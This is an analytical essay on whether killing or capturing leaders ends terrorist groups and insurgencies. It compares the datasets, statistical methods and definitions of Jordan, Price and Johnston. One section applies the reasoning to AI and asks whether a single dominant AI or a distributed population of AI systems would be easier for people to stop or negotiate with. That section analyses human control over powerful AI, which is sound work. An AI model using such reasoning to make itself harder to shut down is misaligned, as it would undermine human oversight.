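# Leadership decapitation and the resilience of centralized and networked organizations

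## What is leadership decapitation, and why might it end an organization?

Leadership decapitation is the killing or capture of an organization's top leader or leaders to end or weaken the organization. Governments have tried it against terrorist groups, insurgencies and drug cartels, and sometimes against other governments. It is a prominent part of Israeli and American counterterrorism policy. The best-known case is the American raid in Pakistan that killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, in May 2011. In *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), the political scientist Jenna Jordan counted 1,276 arrests and killings of terrorist leaders between 1970 and 2016.

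Scholars disagree about whether such operations work. Some credit them with destroying whole movements, while others think they achieve little or make matters worse. Much of the disagreement is about data and method, but the underlying question, which applies to any organization, is what a leader does that no other member could.

Researchers define "leader" differently. Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), counts only the person or people at the very top, while Jordan's book, as the review *No Silver Bullets* describes it, also includes other high-ranking leaders. A tally that includes lieutenants will contain many removals that nobody would expect to end a group. Collapse means the end of an organization's activity, and each researcher needs a rule for dating it. Price treats a group as finished once two years pass without a violent attack, and he dates its end to the year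 of its last attack. Under that rule, a group that gives up violence has ended, even if its members still meet regularly.

### Hierarchies, networks and institutions

A hierarchy is an organization in which orders pass down from a recognized top, as in an army. A network is an organization whose members are linked to one another but have no single chain of command. In *The Advent of Netwar (Revisited)* (2001), John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt sort networks into three forms according to who can reach whom.

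In a chain network, people, goods or messages move along a line of separate contacts. Smuggling often works this way. A courier deals only with the person who hands over the parcel and the person who receives it, and a message from one end of the line has to pass through everybody in between. In a hub network, also called a star, the members reach each other through one central member, much as the branches of a franchise do. The central member passes things between the others but does not necessarily give them orders. In an all-channel network, every member has a direct link to every other. Arquilla and Ronfeldt's example is a set of militant peace groups that work together.

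Real organizations mix these forms. A group may have an all-channel council at its core and run its operations through chains, or it may keep small hierarchies inside a loose overall network. An organization made up of secret cells is not necessarily a network, because a hierarchy can also be divided into cells.

The all-channel form matters most for decapitation because, in its ideal version, it has "no precise heart or head that can be targeted". RAND's *It Takes a Network* (2002) applied the idea to al-Qaeda less than a year after the September 11 attacks, arguing that most networks do not depend on one great leader, or even on several. But Arquilla and Ronfeldt call the all-channel form the hardest of the three to organize and sustain, partly because it may need dense communication. They also think its performance over time may depend on members sharing a doctrine deeply enough to act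 without instructions. They describe an ideal type, which leaves open how often real groups come close to it.

An institutionalized organization has offices, rules and records that outlast the people who hold its posts. Jordan uses the word "bureaucratized" for groups that divide up administrative duties and follow set procedures, and in an article for The Cipher Brief she adds that they have clear mechanisms for succession. Institutionalization differs from hierarchy. An organization whose founder gives every order personally and writes none of them down is very hierarchical but has almost no institutions.

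### When losing a leader should matter

Price, an American army officer who taught social science at West Point, argues that decapitation can work only if the leader is important to the group's success and hard to replace. Removing a leader changes little if his followers hardly depend on him or a deputy can quickly take over.

These conditions are harder to meet than they may sound. Scholars of business have struggled to show that chief executives affect firms' performance very much, because boards, regulators, markets and habit limit what any one executive can do. Price thinks terrorist leaders are different because, unless a state sponsors the group, they answer to no superior and can shape everything from the group's identity to the pace of its attacks. He argues that three characteristics of terrorist groups make their leaders more important and harder to replace.

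Members of a violent organization share danger, which makes them unusually cohesive, and very cohesive organizations tend to be unstable when the leadership changes. The leader also has no legal authority over followers and cannot, for example, sue them for breach of contract. He has to rely on charisma to attract people, control them and persuade them to risk their lives, and a deputy who takes over does not inherit that charisma.

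Because these groups are clandestine, written procedures that would help a successor would also help the police. In 2007, for example, American forces obtained a set of al-Qaeda personnel records from Sinjar, in Iraq. Leaders who fear their own subordinates also have a more selfish reason to keep procedures vague and avoid training an heir. Sabri al-Banna, who led the Abu Nidal Organization, had 170 followers killed in a single night because he suspected them of treachery.

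They are also values-based, meaning they keep members more through belief than pay. Price borrows the historian James MacGregor Burns's distinction between transactional leaders, who offer followers something in return for their work, and transformational leaders, who change what followers want. Transformational leaders are scarce. After the West German police jailed Andreas Baader of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, the next generation of leaders may well have been better managers than he was, but they lacked his ideological standing and never gained his degree of control.

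Price uses drug cartels as a contrasting case. They are violent and clandestine, but they exist to make money, which attracts a steady supply of people willing to lead them despite the danger. The cocaine trade continued after Colombian and American forces killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993. In a leaked 2010 report, US Customs and Border Protection concluded that removing key cartel figures had no effect on the flow of drugs. The comparison is useful because it separates a leader's importance from how hard he is to replace. Escobar mattered a great deal to his own cartel, but other people took over the trade.

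Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, accepts that the distinction between values-based and profit-based groups matters but doubts that all terrorist groups are values-based. Some pay their members, and others offer a sense of community, which is also a reward to the individual. She points out that Price never defines charisma, and that many clandestine groups do keep records. Al-Qaeda in Iraq and its successor, the Islamic State of Iraq, for example, developed bureaucratic traits despite the danger to their security. Her main complaint is that a theory in which every terrorist group is violent, clandestine and values-based will predict success far too often, because it can't explain why one group falls apart and another does not. That objection to the theory seems right, but Price's two conditions are still usable if they are checked for each group separately instead of assumed for all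 terrorist groups.

### What leaders supply

Michael Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)*, starts by asking why anyone joins a terrorist organization. If the struggle succeeds, everyone on that side benefits, including those who stayed at home, while those who fought risk prison or death. An organization has to overcome this problem before it can do anything else, and a leader can help in two ways.

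Leaders contribute inspiration and operational direction. A charismatic leader makes people willing to sacrifice themselves for him and his cause. He may also supply the ideology, which Freeman defines as an account of what is wrong, what should replace it, who is to blame, which methods are legitimate, and how the present fight fits into a longer history. Operational direction includes choosing between violence and politics, picking targets and methods, and running recruitment, money, training and alliances.

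A founder's personal appeal and operational control can both fade as a group grows. New members never meet the founder, so his appeal has to pass into texts, rituals and symbols, a process the sociologist Max Weber called the routinization of charisma. Bin Laden's writings and videos let people act in al-Qaeda's name without ever meeting a member. Operations also become too large for one person to control, so the group may bureaucratize, as Hezbollah did with its governing council and its separate divisions for fighting, politics and social services, or it may push decisions down to local units. A forceful new leader can reverse this by pulling control back to the centre.

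This gives four possible positions, and Freeman expects something different from decapitation in each.

| What the leader still supplies | Expected effect of removing him |
|---|---|
| Inspiration and operational direction | Greatest |
| Inspiration only | Partial: loss of focus, splits, members drifting away |
| Operational direction only | Partial: worse attacks, weaker recruitment and finance |
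| Neither | Least, even after repeated strikes |

Freeman puts Shoko Asahara, the founder of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, in the top row. Members of the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing twelve people. Asahara invented the doctrine, presented himself as an enlightened being with the power to save the world, decided on the attack and selected the subway lines. After the police arrested him that May, the group changed its name to Aleph and renounced violence. The case fits the theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of losing one man, because the police imprisoned the rest of the leadership too and had detained 350 members by the end of the year. Abimael Guzmán of Peru's Shining Path belongs in the second row, because regional commanders were making most of the daily decisions by the time he was captured in 1992.

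Algeria's Armed Islamic Group shows the limits of the scheme. It had about eleven leaders in twelve years, and government forces or rivals killed at least eight of them. In Freeman's reading, its leaders became more important over that period, eventually supplying both functions, yet the group survived repeated removals until defections had reduced it to perhaps 100 fighters in 2003. Freeman argues that a leader's importance is necessary for decapitation to work but not sufficient, since the outcome also depends on the quality of the successor, how the group defends itself and whether sympathizers rally to it. He also insists that analysts judge a leader's importance without looking at what happened after the leader's removal. Otherwise the theory would be circular, because any group's collapse would count as proof that its leader had mattered.

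### Reasons for doubt

In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), a study of campaigns against insurgents, Patrick Johnston groups the standard objections under three headings and then tries to answer them.

One objection is that insurgencies are too durable to collapse when they lose a leader. Classic writers on guerrilla war, including Mao Zedong, put the civilian population at the centre, and an organization with deep roots in society should be able to survive the loss of any individual. Johnston grants that this sounds right for the Vietcong or Algeria's National Liberation Front, but he doubts that it describes most insurgencies, many of which never built structures strong enough to absorb the shock. His best example is the Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna, a communist movement that rose against the government of Sri Lanka in 1971 and again in 1987, relying on the planning and charisma of Rohana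 Wijeweera. Both times the authorities captured him, his subordinates failed to carry out the operations he had planned, and the government quickly won. Johnston adds that even a group that doesn't collapse can lose skilled commanders and, with them, the initiative. A few selected cases can show that some insurgencies are fragile in this way, but they cannot be used to estimate what share are.

The martyrdom objection is that killing a leader makes him a hero, which attracts recruits and provokes revenge. Johnston replies that this assumes the leader is popular, when the information used to find him may well come from his own followers or the people around him. He also argues that militants act mostly on calculation rather than grief, and that a successful strike may frighten off recruits by showing that the state is strong and well informed.

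Jordan answers both points in her review, and I think she has the stronger argument on revenge attacks, if not on recruitment. A retaliatory bombing takes only a handful of people, so it can follow even if most of the group disliked the leader. Retaliation may also be a calculated attempt to prove that the group still functions. After the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, the chief bomb maker of the Palestinian group Hamas, four bus bombings killed more than fifty people. Johnston's point about informers has a similar weakness, since a single informer can betray a leader whom thousands admire. Neither argument establishes whether martyrdom brings in enough new members to outweigh the loss of a leader.

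The remaining objection is that decapitation forces a group to decentralize, leaving scattered cells that are harder to defeat than the original group. Johnston disputes this too, and the evidence on hierarchies and networks is directly relevant.

### The same argument applied to AI

These ideas about leaders and networks have a counterpart in a claim about artificial intelligence. A unipolar AI is a situation in which one AI system holds decisive power. A distributed AI population consists of many AI systems that share power, with no single one in command. The claim has two parts:

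- A unipolar AI has one place to stop it and one party to talk to. People who wanted to halt it would know where to act, and people who wanted terms would know whom to approach.
- A distributed AI population has neither. Shutting down one system would leave the others running, and no system could make a promise on behalf of the rest.

In human organizations, the person whose removal would stop the group is not always the person who can negotiate for it. A founder in prison may have no part in daily operations and yet be the only person whose call for peace his followers would heed. A commander whose death would cripple a group may lack the authority to commit it to a truce. The claim about AI covers both stopping a group and negotiating with it, and each part needs its own evidence.

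Price's conditions also show the assumptions behind the claim. A unipolar AI would be easy to stop only if the system in power were indispensable to whatever it controls and nothing were ready to replace it. A distributed population would be hard to stop only if losing any one system mattered little or the others could fill the gap.

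## Are groups that lose their leaders more likely to end?

Researchers have drawn very different conclusions about whether groups that lose their leaders are more likely to end. Jordan, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reported that groups that lost their leaders ended less often than groups that did not. Price found that groups that lost their leaders ended sooner. Johnston, who studied insurgencies, found that governments were more likely to win in years when they removed a leader than in years when they tried and failed. A clean answer would require removing the leaders of randomly chosen terrorist groups and comparing how long those groups and the others lasted. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers have to study operations that governments chose to carry out, against groups they had reasons for choosing.

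### Jordan's percentages

Until 2009 the statistical evidence was thin. Price describes two of the earlier studies. Lisa Langdon and her colleagues examined nineteen movements between 1750 and 2004, including the Shining Path and the Mormon Church, and concluded that a group can generally change leaders without endangering its survival. Aaron Mannes compared the frequency of attacks before and after sixty decapitation strikes, but most of his results were too weak to rule out chance.

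Jordan's much larger 2009 study covered 298 incidents of leadership targeting from 1945 to 2004 and compared groups that had lost a leader with groups that never had. According to her summary for the Combating Terrorism Center, 53% of the decapitated groups fell apart, while 70% of the others were no longer active. She concluded that decapitation does not make a group more likely to collapse, and that in some cases it makes the group more resilient. In that summary, written just after the raid that killed bin Laden, she used this evidence to predict that his death was unlikely to be a significant blow to al-Qaeda.

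Jordan's 2019 book uses far more data. Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues (2021), in *Book Review Roundtable*, put the dataset at over 1,000 decapitation events against 180 groups, an average of more than five per group. The events are very unevenly spread, with Hamas alone surviving 81 targeting incidents, according to a review from NDU Press (2023). The review also reports Jordan's main conclusions, that decapitation sometimes works but is unlikely to have much effect on organizations such as Hamas, al-Qaeda or the Islamic State. Craig Whiteside, an Islamic State specialist who contributed to the roundtable, finds her conclusion convincing and calls her statistical modelling sophisticated. The problem described next therefore applies to the 2009 percentages, but not necessarily to the book.

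### How the percentages can mislead

The longer a group lasts, the more time the police have to catch its leader. A group that falls apart after eighteen months may be gone before they have identified one. Groups that lose their leaders will therefore have lasted longer, on average, than groups that don't, even if losing a leader has no effect on survival.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Of 100 groups, 50 last exactly two years. The other 50 all reach year 20, when half end and half continue. Every group has a 5% chance each year of losing its leader, and losing a leader has no effect on how long a group lasts.

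A short-lived group has a 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, chance of getting through both its years with its leader in place, so about five of the fifty lose theirs. A long-lived group has to escape twenty times in a row, and the chance of that is only about 36%, so about 32 of the fifty lose a leader. An analyst who arrives at the end of year 20 and counts would see this:

| | Lost a leader | Never lost a leader |
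|---|---|---|
| Short-lived groups, all ended | 5 | 45 |
| Long-lived groups, ended | 16 | 9 |
| Long-lived groups, still active | 16 | 9 |
| **Share that have ended** | **57%** | **86%** |

In the example, decapitation appears to protect groups by 29 percentage points, even though it has no effect. Medical researchers call this immortal time bias. The same bias occurs in drug trials, where a patient has to live long enough to receive the treatment.

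Jordan's gap was 17 points, smaller than the gap that bookkeeping alone produced in this example. Her percentages are therefore compatible with decapitation doing harm, doing nothing or doing some good. The example doesn't show that bias explains her result, because the size of the distortion depends on how many groups die young and how often governments catch leaders, and the example uses made-up numbers for both. Jordan partly addressed the problem by sorting groups by age. She reported for the Combating Terrorism Center that decapitation was only seven percent less effective than doing nothing for groups under 20 years old. But that age band still mixes groups that lasted one year with groups that lasted nineteen.

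### Price's survival model

The remedy is to ask when each group ended rather than whether it did. If decapitation hastens a group's end, then among groups of the same age still active in a given year, those that have already lost a leader should be more likely to end that year than those that haven't.

Statisticians call a group's risk of ending at a given moment, provided that it has survived until then, its hazard rate. Price estimated it with the Cox model, a standard tool in medical research for comparing how long patients survive. For any group the model gives

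hazard at age *t* = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline risk shared by all groups of age *t*, and the researcher does not have to know its shape. Each *x* is a characteristic of the group, such as whether it has an ally, and each *b* measures how strongly that characteristic is related to the risk of ending. For a yes-or-no characteristic, exp(*b*) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that groups with the characteristic have twice the risk of ending at any given age as groups without it, 0.5 means half the risk, and 1 means no difference.

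The method addresses the problem in Jordan's percentages in two ways. It treats groups still active when the study closed as having lasted at least that long, rather than as permanent survivors. It also counts a group as decapitated only from the year it loses its leader, so if that happens in year eight, the first seven years count as years without decapitation.

For the hundred imaginary groups, this gives a hazard ratio of 1, which is correct because decapitation has no effect on them. At the end of year two, five of the roughly ten groups that have lost a leader end, as do 45 of the roughly ninety that have not. The risk is one half in both cases, and it is again one half in both at year 20.

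Price's data cover 207 groups from 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008. They include 204 killings or captures of top leaders and 95 other changes of leadership, such as resignations, expulsions and natural deaths. Price generally included only groups that had carried out at least four attacks, at least one of them fatal, although he also included groups that the major powers listed as terrorist. The attack requirement was meant to exclude groups like Germany's Autonomous Decorators, whose only recorded action was throwing bags of paint at the Interior Ministry in January 2001. Price dated each group from its first attack because the founding dates of clandestine organizations are often unknown.

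Because it was unclear how long the effect of losing a leader lasts, the study tested three assumptions: that it is permanent, that it wears off after two years, and that it applies only in the year of the loss. Under each assumption, the risk of ending was 3.6 to 6.7 times as high for groups that had lost a leader as for those that had not. The study also accounted for other influences on a group's survival. Groups with allies were up to 52% less likely to end, groups with rivals were 39% less likely, and groups fighting richer states were more likely.

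A hazard ratio of that size multiplies a risk that is usually small, so the effect is less dramatic than it sounds. If a group would otherwise have a 5% chance of ending in a given year, a ratio of 3.6 raises that to about 18%, and it would probably still survive the year. Price reports that only 40 of the 131 decapitated groups, about 30%, ended within two years of losing their leader. Even if Price's figures are all correct, a government that expects a group to collapse after a successful raid will usually be disappointed.

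The range also averages over an effect that changes as a group ages. The basic Cox model assumes that a hazard ratio stays constant over a group's life. Price's measure of decapitation violated this assumption so strongly that the model as a whole also failed the test. He added a term that lets the effect shrink with time, which gave a hazard ratio of almost 9 in a group's first year and much lower ones for older groups.

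### Two counts that disagree

Price's article gives two different counts of the groups that ended, which matters for anyone comparing his raw numbers with Jordan's. In his table, 93 of the 131 groups that had lost a leader had ended, as had 44 of the 76 that had not lost one, for a total of 137. In the text, however, Price writes that 131 groups ended and 76 were still active, which are the table's totals for groups with and without a decapitation.

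He may have mixed up two columns or worked from two versions of the data. The second explanation would also account for the different figures for religious groups, with 21 endings in the table and 19 in the text. The table looks more reliable. Its rows add up to the same totals whether the groups are sorted by size or by ideology, and 93 out of 131 is 71%, which agrees with his statement that 70% of decapitated groups no longer exist.

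On the table's figures, 71% of decapitated groups had ended, compared with 58% of the others. Even if all six doubtful endings belonged to decapitated groups, their share would still be 66%. Jordan's 2009 comparison was equally crude and had the same bias towards making decapitation look useless, but it gave the opposite result.

Price's exclusion of groups with fewer than four attacks may be part of the reason. He suspected that most such groups end soon after one or two attacks, and they rarely last long enough to lose a leader. A dataset that includes them will therefore contain more groups that ended without losing a leader than his does. This exclusion could also leave out some cases in which decapitation worked. If the police caught a leader after his group's second attack and the group then vanished, Price's data would usually omit it.

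### Did losing the leader cause the ending?

Comparing groups of the same age does not solve a harder problem, which is that groups that lose their leaders may already be in trouble. A careless group is easier to both penetrate and destroy, and a government that is closing in on an organization will tend to catch the leader along with everybody else. Aum Shinrikyo lost its leader, Asahara, in the same months that police detained hundreds of his followers. Johnston argues that militant leaders tend to be killed or captured at key moments in a campaign, when the government may already be more likely to win or lose, and that earlier large studies had not dealt with this.

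In the roundtable by Tankel and colleagues, Whiteside raises the related difficulty that governments almost never target leaders alone. The American defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld's October 2001 guidance for the campaign against terrorism listed attacking terrorist organizations, including their leaders, as one of eight strategic objectives, and other parts of the plan dealt with freezing money and ending state sponsorship. Any study of decapitation is therefore likely to pick up some of the effect of other measures. Price's only measure of how hard a state was fighting terrorism was its national income per person, which he admits is imperfect. Income can distinguish Germany from Myanmar, but it hardly changes when a government launches a crackdown.

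To test whether decapitation only seems to work because weak groups and reckless leaders get caught, Price looked at leaders whom no government had removed. If that were the explanation, a leader's death from illness or a car crash should make no difference. He found that groups whose leader died in this way were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had not had such a loss. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if such deaths had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time. The usual cut-off in this field is 5%. Price still considers the result impressive because several of these leaders had been ill for years, which gave their groups time to prepare.

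The test is sensible, but it rests on very few cases. Price mentions 16 observations of natural death in the text and 11 cases in a footnote. No group ended in the year its leader died naturally, so he could detect an effect only by using a model in which the effect lasts for the rest of the group's life. In the model that covers only the year of the loss, killing or capturing a leader multiplied the group's risk of ending by about 7. If losing the leader fully explained that increase, one might expect at least one of the natural deaths to have ended a group quickly. Perhaps none did because the leaders had long illnesses and prepared successors. Another possible explanation is that many groups that end in the same year as a decapitation end because of the wider police operation.

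Price also found that groups whose leaders resigned were 4.7 times as likely to end in that year, and groups that expelled their leaders were 5.8 times as likely. These increases were not statistically distinguishable from the increase after decapitation. He takes this as evidence that any loss of a leader is dangerous to a group, and suggests that governments could get the same result by stirring up quarrels inside it. But members may expel a leader, or a leader may resign, because the group is already failing.

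In her review of the article, Jordan objects that only 30% of decapitated groups ended within two years, and that a group that ends ten years after losing its leader may have ended for a different reason. This is a fair objection to the version of the model that treats the effect as permanent, because a group whose leader went to prison in 1985 and which gave up in 1999 would count in favour of decapitation. It has much less force against the versions that stop counting after one or two years, which also gave high ratios. But those versions are the most exposed to the problem of the final police sweep. Price can answer each objection separately, but no single version of his model answers both.

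### Comparing hits with near misses

If governments strike when they are already winning, one solution is to compare only cases in which they struck. Suppose two armies each attack a rebel leader's camp. One leader is in his tent, and the other left an hour earlier. If luck decided which leader was there, the two rebellions were alike until then, and any later difference between them should come from the loss of the leader.

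Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken had already used this design on national leaders in "Hit or Miss?" (2009), a study of how assassinations affect institutions and war. As Johnston restates their assumption, historical circumstances may well determine when somebody makes an attempt, but whether it succeeds is close to random. Price cites their work as an exception to the general view that killing leaders does not change how states behave. The assumption is easier to believe of an assassin who fires at a president from a crowd, where a few centimetres may decide the outcome, than of an army conducting a manhunt.

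Johnston gives examples to show that luck matters there too. During the American expedition into Mexico in 1916, infiltrators poisoned the breakfast coffee of the rebel leader Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half the cup but suffered only a minor illness. In the first Chechen war, Russian agents allegedly stopped the driver who was due to take the Chechen leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, to a conference in Moscow, and hid explosives under the car's seats while the police questioned him. The driver used the car for weeks with the explosives inside, but Dudayev's plans changed and he travelled with somebody else. Dudayev is also on Johnston's list of successful removals, for 1996.

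To build his dataset Johnston identified the top leaders of insurgent groups, searched English-language news for attempts to kill or capture them, and confirmed each attempt with a second source. He left out rumoured plots, as well as operations in which the leader got away before the attempt took place. He counted 118 attempts, of which 46 succeeded, drawn from 90 counterinsurgency campaigns between 1975 and 2003. (His summary table has a total of 119 attempts, and its rows add up to 120. The difference is too small to affect anything.)

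Governments may prefer to hide failed attempts, and a dataset missing many of them would be a poor basis for this method. Johnston replies that insurgents have good reason to publicize a failed attempt, because it makes the government look incompetent. He adds that missing failures would bias his results only if they clustered around the turning points of wars, when the press pays most attention.

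### The balance test and the results

Johnston then checked whether the successful and failed attempts were alike. He compared the government's level of democracy, income per person, population, the size of the armed forces, the average elevation of the war zone, and its distance from the capital, all for the year before each attempt. If success were random, the averages should be about the same, and five of the six were. The exception was population. Successful attempts took place in countries that were roughly twice as populous, converting from the logarithms in his table (p = 0.07). India probably accounts for much of that difference, since 11 of the 46 successes were there.

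The main analysis covers 103 campaign-years, each a year of one campaign in which the government made at least one attempt to remove the insurgents' leader. The government removed the leader in 45 of them and failed in 58. In the years when it succeeded, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end, and the government was 32 points more likely to defeat the insurgents. These estimates are uncertain because there are so few cases. The standard errors imply a plausible range of roughly 12 to 43 points for the campaign ending and 18 to 46 for government victory. But both ranges are well above zero, and the effects are very large compared with the average rates in Johnston's data, where a campaign had about a 9% chance of ending in any given year and the government had about a 5% chance of winning.

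The gap between hits and misses could arise because hits help the government or because misses hurt it, for instance by killing bystanders and driving people towards the rebels. To separate these explanations, Johnston added the years without any attempt, some 930 campaign-years in all, and matched years with similar measured characteristics. Compared with no attempt, success raised the chance of the campaign ending by 28 percentage points, and failure lowered it by at most 3, an effect he could not distinguish from zero. He says this part of the evidence is more speculative, because governments do not choose at random when to strike.

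He also found less violence after successful attempts in four of six versions of the analysis. When he did not adjust for region and type of attempt, neither the fall in deaths nor the change in attacks was statistically significant. (The estimate for attacks is slightly positive in his table, although his text calls it negative.) When he adjusted for both, estimated deaths were lower by more than 80% and attacks by about half.

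That jump calls for some caution about the violence results. If luck alone separated hits from misses, adding information about region and method should hardly change the estimates. Those for the end of campaigns stay between 26 and 29 points whatever he adds, but the coefficient for deaths more than doubles. The figures for deaths may just be noisy, as Johnston warns, since they combine government troops, civilians and insurgents. Still, they support his argument less strongly than the results on how campaigns end.

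### Was it really luck?

The result depends on whether hits and misses differ only by chance, which the balance test does not settle. Income, elevation and distance from the capital change slowly or not at all during a war. None of the six measures shows who was winning, how good the government's informers were, or whether the leader had run out of places to hide. An army that has surrounded the last of the rebels is much more likely to get their leader than one raiding a camp deep in hostile territory. It is also much more likely to win that year, whether or not it gets him.

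The last entry on Johnston's list of successes is the Sri Lankan government's killing of Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, in 2009. By then the army had taken almost all of the Tigers' territory, and he died in the final days of the war. The data record a successful decapitation followed by a government victory in the same year, but it is hard to argue that the war would have lasted much longer if he had escaped. This case proves nothing about the other 45, and some of those look much more like luck, but the method depends on excluding cases like this one.

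The method of attack also matters. Raids and sweeps got the leader 64% of the time, shootings 44%, combat operations 32% and bombs 29%. Some of that gap must come from planning and intelligence. Johnston's main results barely change when he allows for the type of attempt, which is somewhat reassuring.

Johnston found that killing a leader raised the chance of the campaign ending by about 38 percentage points, whereas capturing one raised it by about 3, which is not statistically significant. This gap is puzzling, because if the organization suffers from losing its leader's skill and authority, capture should do nearly as much damage as death. Johnston suggests that a death hurts morale and capacity more. Governments may also kill leaders in the kind of heavy fighting that ends wars. The sample is small, with only 25 attempts counted as non-lethal, and Price found no reliable difference between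 killing and capture in the terrorist groups he studied.

The most basic of Jordan's objections in her review is that comparing successful and failed attempts leaves out groups that nobody attacked, which must also be followed to know whether decapitation is a good strategy. This seems mistaken for the narrower question of what happens to a group when it loses its leader. Failed attempts are a better comparison there than groups nobody attacked, because governments had targeted the leaders in both the successful and the failed attempts. She has a point on the policy question, because a government has to decide whether to start hunting leaders at all, and its attempts will fail more often than they succeed. Johnston's matched analysis includes years without attempts, so he has at least a partial answer to her objection.

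She also points out that groups that faced failed attempts may have lost leaders at other times. The list of successes supports her point, since Algeria's Armed Islamic Group appears on it five times between 1992 and 2002, and the Indonesian government's war against Fretilin, the independence movement of East Timor, appears three times. Each removal counts as a separate test, but an organization on its fourth leader is not in the same condition as one that has just lost its founder. A group that reappears on the list also survived the earlier removals.

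She also complains that the data stop in 2003, before a long run of operations that failed to destroy the targeted groups. That is mostly right, although the list includes five successful attempts to remove leaders from 2004 to 2009. One was the 2006 killing of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later became the Islamic State. Johnston urges caution in extending his findings on Islamist groups because his dataset leaves out Islamist insurgencies from the period after September 11, 2001, although al-Zarqawi is on his list.

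### What each researcher counts as success

Some of the disagreement disappears once the definitions are side by side.

| | Whose removal counts | What counts as success | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | Top leaders and others near the top | The group collapses | Two years, by Price's account |
| Price | Top leader or co-leaders only | The group's yearly risk of ending goes up | From one year to no limit |
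| Johnston | Most powerful figure or figures only | The campaign ends, the government wins, or violence falls | The same year |

The Shining Path shows how much the measure of success matters. Johnston writes that Guzmán's capture in 1992 crippled the group's bid for power, and nobody seriously disputes that it was a disaster for the organization. Yet the group survived, and it appears on Johnston's list again for 1999, when the government captured Guzmán's successor, Oscar Ramírez. Guzmán's arrest counts as a failure if the test is whether the group collapsed within two years, but as a great success if the test is whether Peru became safer.

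Price argues that Jordan's standard for success is too strict. Everybody in the field agrees that no single measure destroys terrorist groups, he says, so decapitation should not be judged by whether it does so within two years. He compares it to chemotherapy, which doctors would abandon if they looked only at how patients felt in the first weeks. The comparison assumes that decapitation causes a group's later decline, which Price needs to prove, but his objection to the standard is reasonable. The Wilson Quarterly (2010), in a summary of Jordan's study, also notes that policymakers may be content to weaken a group without destroying it. Jordan replies that the weakened group may become more lethal when younger and more radical leaders take over, but this is a claim about violence and needs separate evidence.

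Price and Jordan disagree little about short-term collapse. Price found that about 70% of decapitated groups still existed after two years. He considers decapitation useful, while Jordan would call the same result a failure. Johnston's view is close to both on this point. He calls the advantage sizable but says that removing a leader is usually not a silver bullet and works best as part of a wider campaign.

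The researchers also study different organizations. Johnston counts insurgent groups whether or not they attack civilians, whereas most terrorism datasets include only groups that do. Jordan thinks this helps to explain his more favourable results, and adds that insurgencies may depend more on their leaders. Megan Stewart, another contributor to the roundtable by Tankel and colleagues, comes close to the opposite view. She argues that the groups in Jordan's book that survive decapitation are really insurgent movements that use terrorism, and that they are tougher than purely terrorist organizations. If she is right, Johnston found large effects in the kind of group where they are least expected. The two claims can't both be true of the same groups, but the line between insurgents and terrorists is so blurred that it is hard to tell which groups each claim covers. Jordan admits that she has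 yet to see a satisfying account of the difference.

Definitions do not explain the whole difference, though. In Jordan's data, decapitated groups had ended less often than other groups, by 17 percentage points, while in Price's they had ended more often, by 13. Both figures are simple shares of groups that no longer exist, so the choice of a two-year or ten-year horizon is not the main issue. The difference must come largely from which groups each researcher included, which years they covered, and how far down the ranks they looked for leaders. Counting lieutenants adds removals that were unlikely to end a group, and it also adds big organizations to the decapitated set, because they have a third-in-command to lose.

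The 2009 percentages are the weakest evidence of cause and effect among the three designs, since they could have arisen even if decapitation had no effect. Price's model removes that bias, and Johnston's comparison does the most to separate the effect of losing a leader from the circumstances in which governments target one. Price and Johnston found effects in the same direction, using different methods and populations. Both studies probably overstate those effects to some degree, because leaders are easiest to catch when their organizations are already losing.

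## Why do older groups survive the loss of a leader?

Jordan and Price disagree about whether decapitation works in general, but both found that it works less well against older groups. Age predicted the outcome better than anything else Jordan measured. She counted a group's age from the year it began terrorist activity and sorted groups into ten-year bands. According to her summary for the Combating Terrorism Center, groups under ten years old were the most likely to collapse after losing a leader. Against groups between 20 and 30, removing the leader was 20% less effective than doing nothing. Groups active for more than 40 years always survived the loss of a leader.

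These figures seem to be percentage points, since Jordan also describes the gap between 53% and 70% as "almost 20%". They have the same weaknesses as her overall comparison. The result for the oldest groups is also probably based on few cases, because her data end in 2004 and a group had to begin its attacks by 1964 to be more than 40 years old. Price's agreement with her is important because his survival model avoids the main bias in her percentages.

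### Price's formula

Price had to let the effect of decapitation shrink with time, because a constant hazard ratio did not fit his data. The ratio in his adjusted model is

hazard ratio = *e*^(2.17 − 0.073*t*)

where *e* is about 2.718 and *t* is a number of years. When *t* is zero, the ratio is *e*^2.17, or about 8.8. Each further year multiplies it by about 0.93, so it halves roughly every nine and a half years.

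| *t* in years | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 1.0 |

Price writes that decapitation may have no effect after about twenty years. By his own formula, however, it still doubles a group's risk of ending at that point, and the effect disappears only near year thirty. He bases the remark on a graph of the effect over time and does not explain it further. The most likely explanation is that few groups last that long, so the estimate becomes less certain. By year twenty, its margin of error may include a ratio of 1, which means no effect. Price could then not rule out that decapitation has no effect, but he would not have shown that it has none. This matters because he advises governments to consider spending less on hunting leaders as a group approaches twenty years old.

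Price is also unclear about what *t* measures. In the main text he applies the ratio of 8.8 to a group in the first year of its existence, which makes *t* the group's age, but in a footnote he describes the years as "years after decapitation". The difference matters for a group that loses its leader fifteen years after its first attack. If *t* is the group's age, the loss multiplies its risk of ending by 2.9. If *t* is the time since the loss, the loss multiplies that risk by 8.8, as it would for a new group, and the formula contains no age effect.

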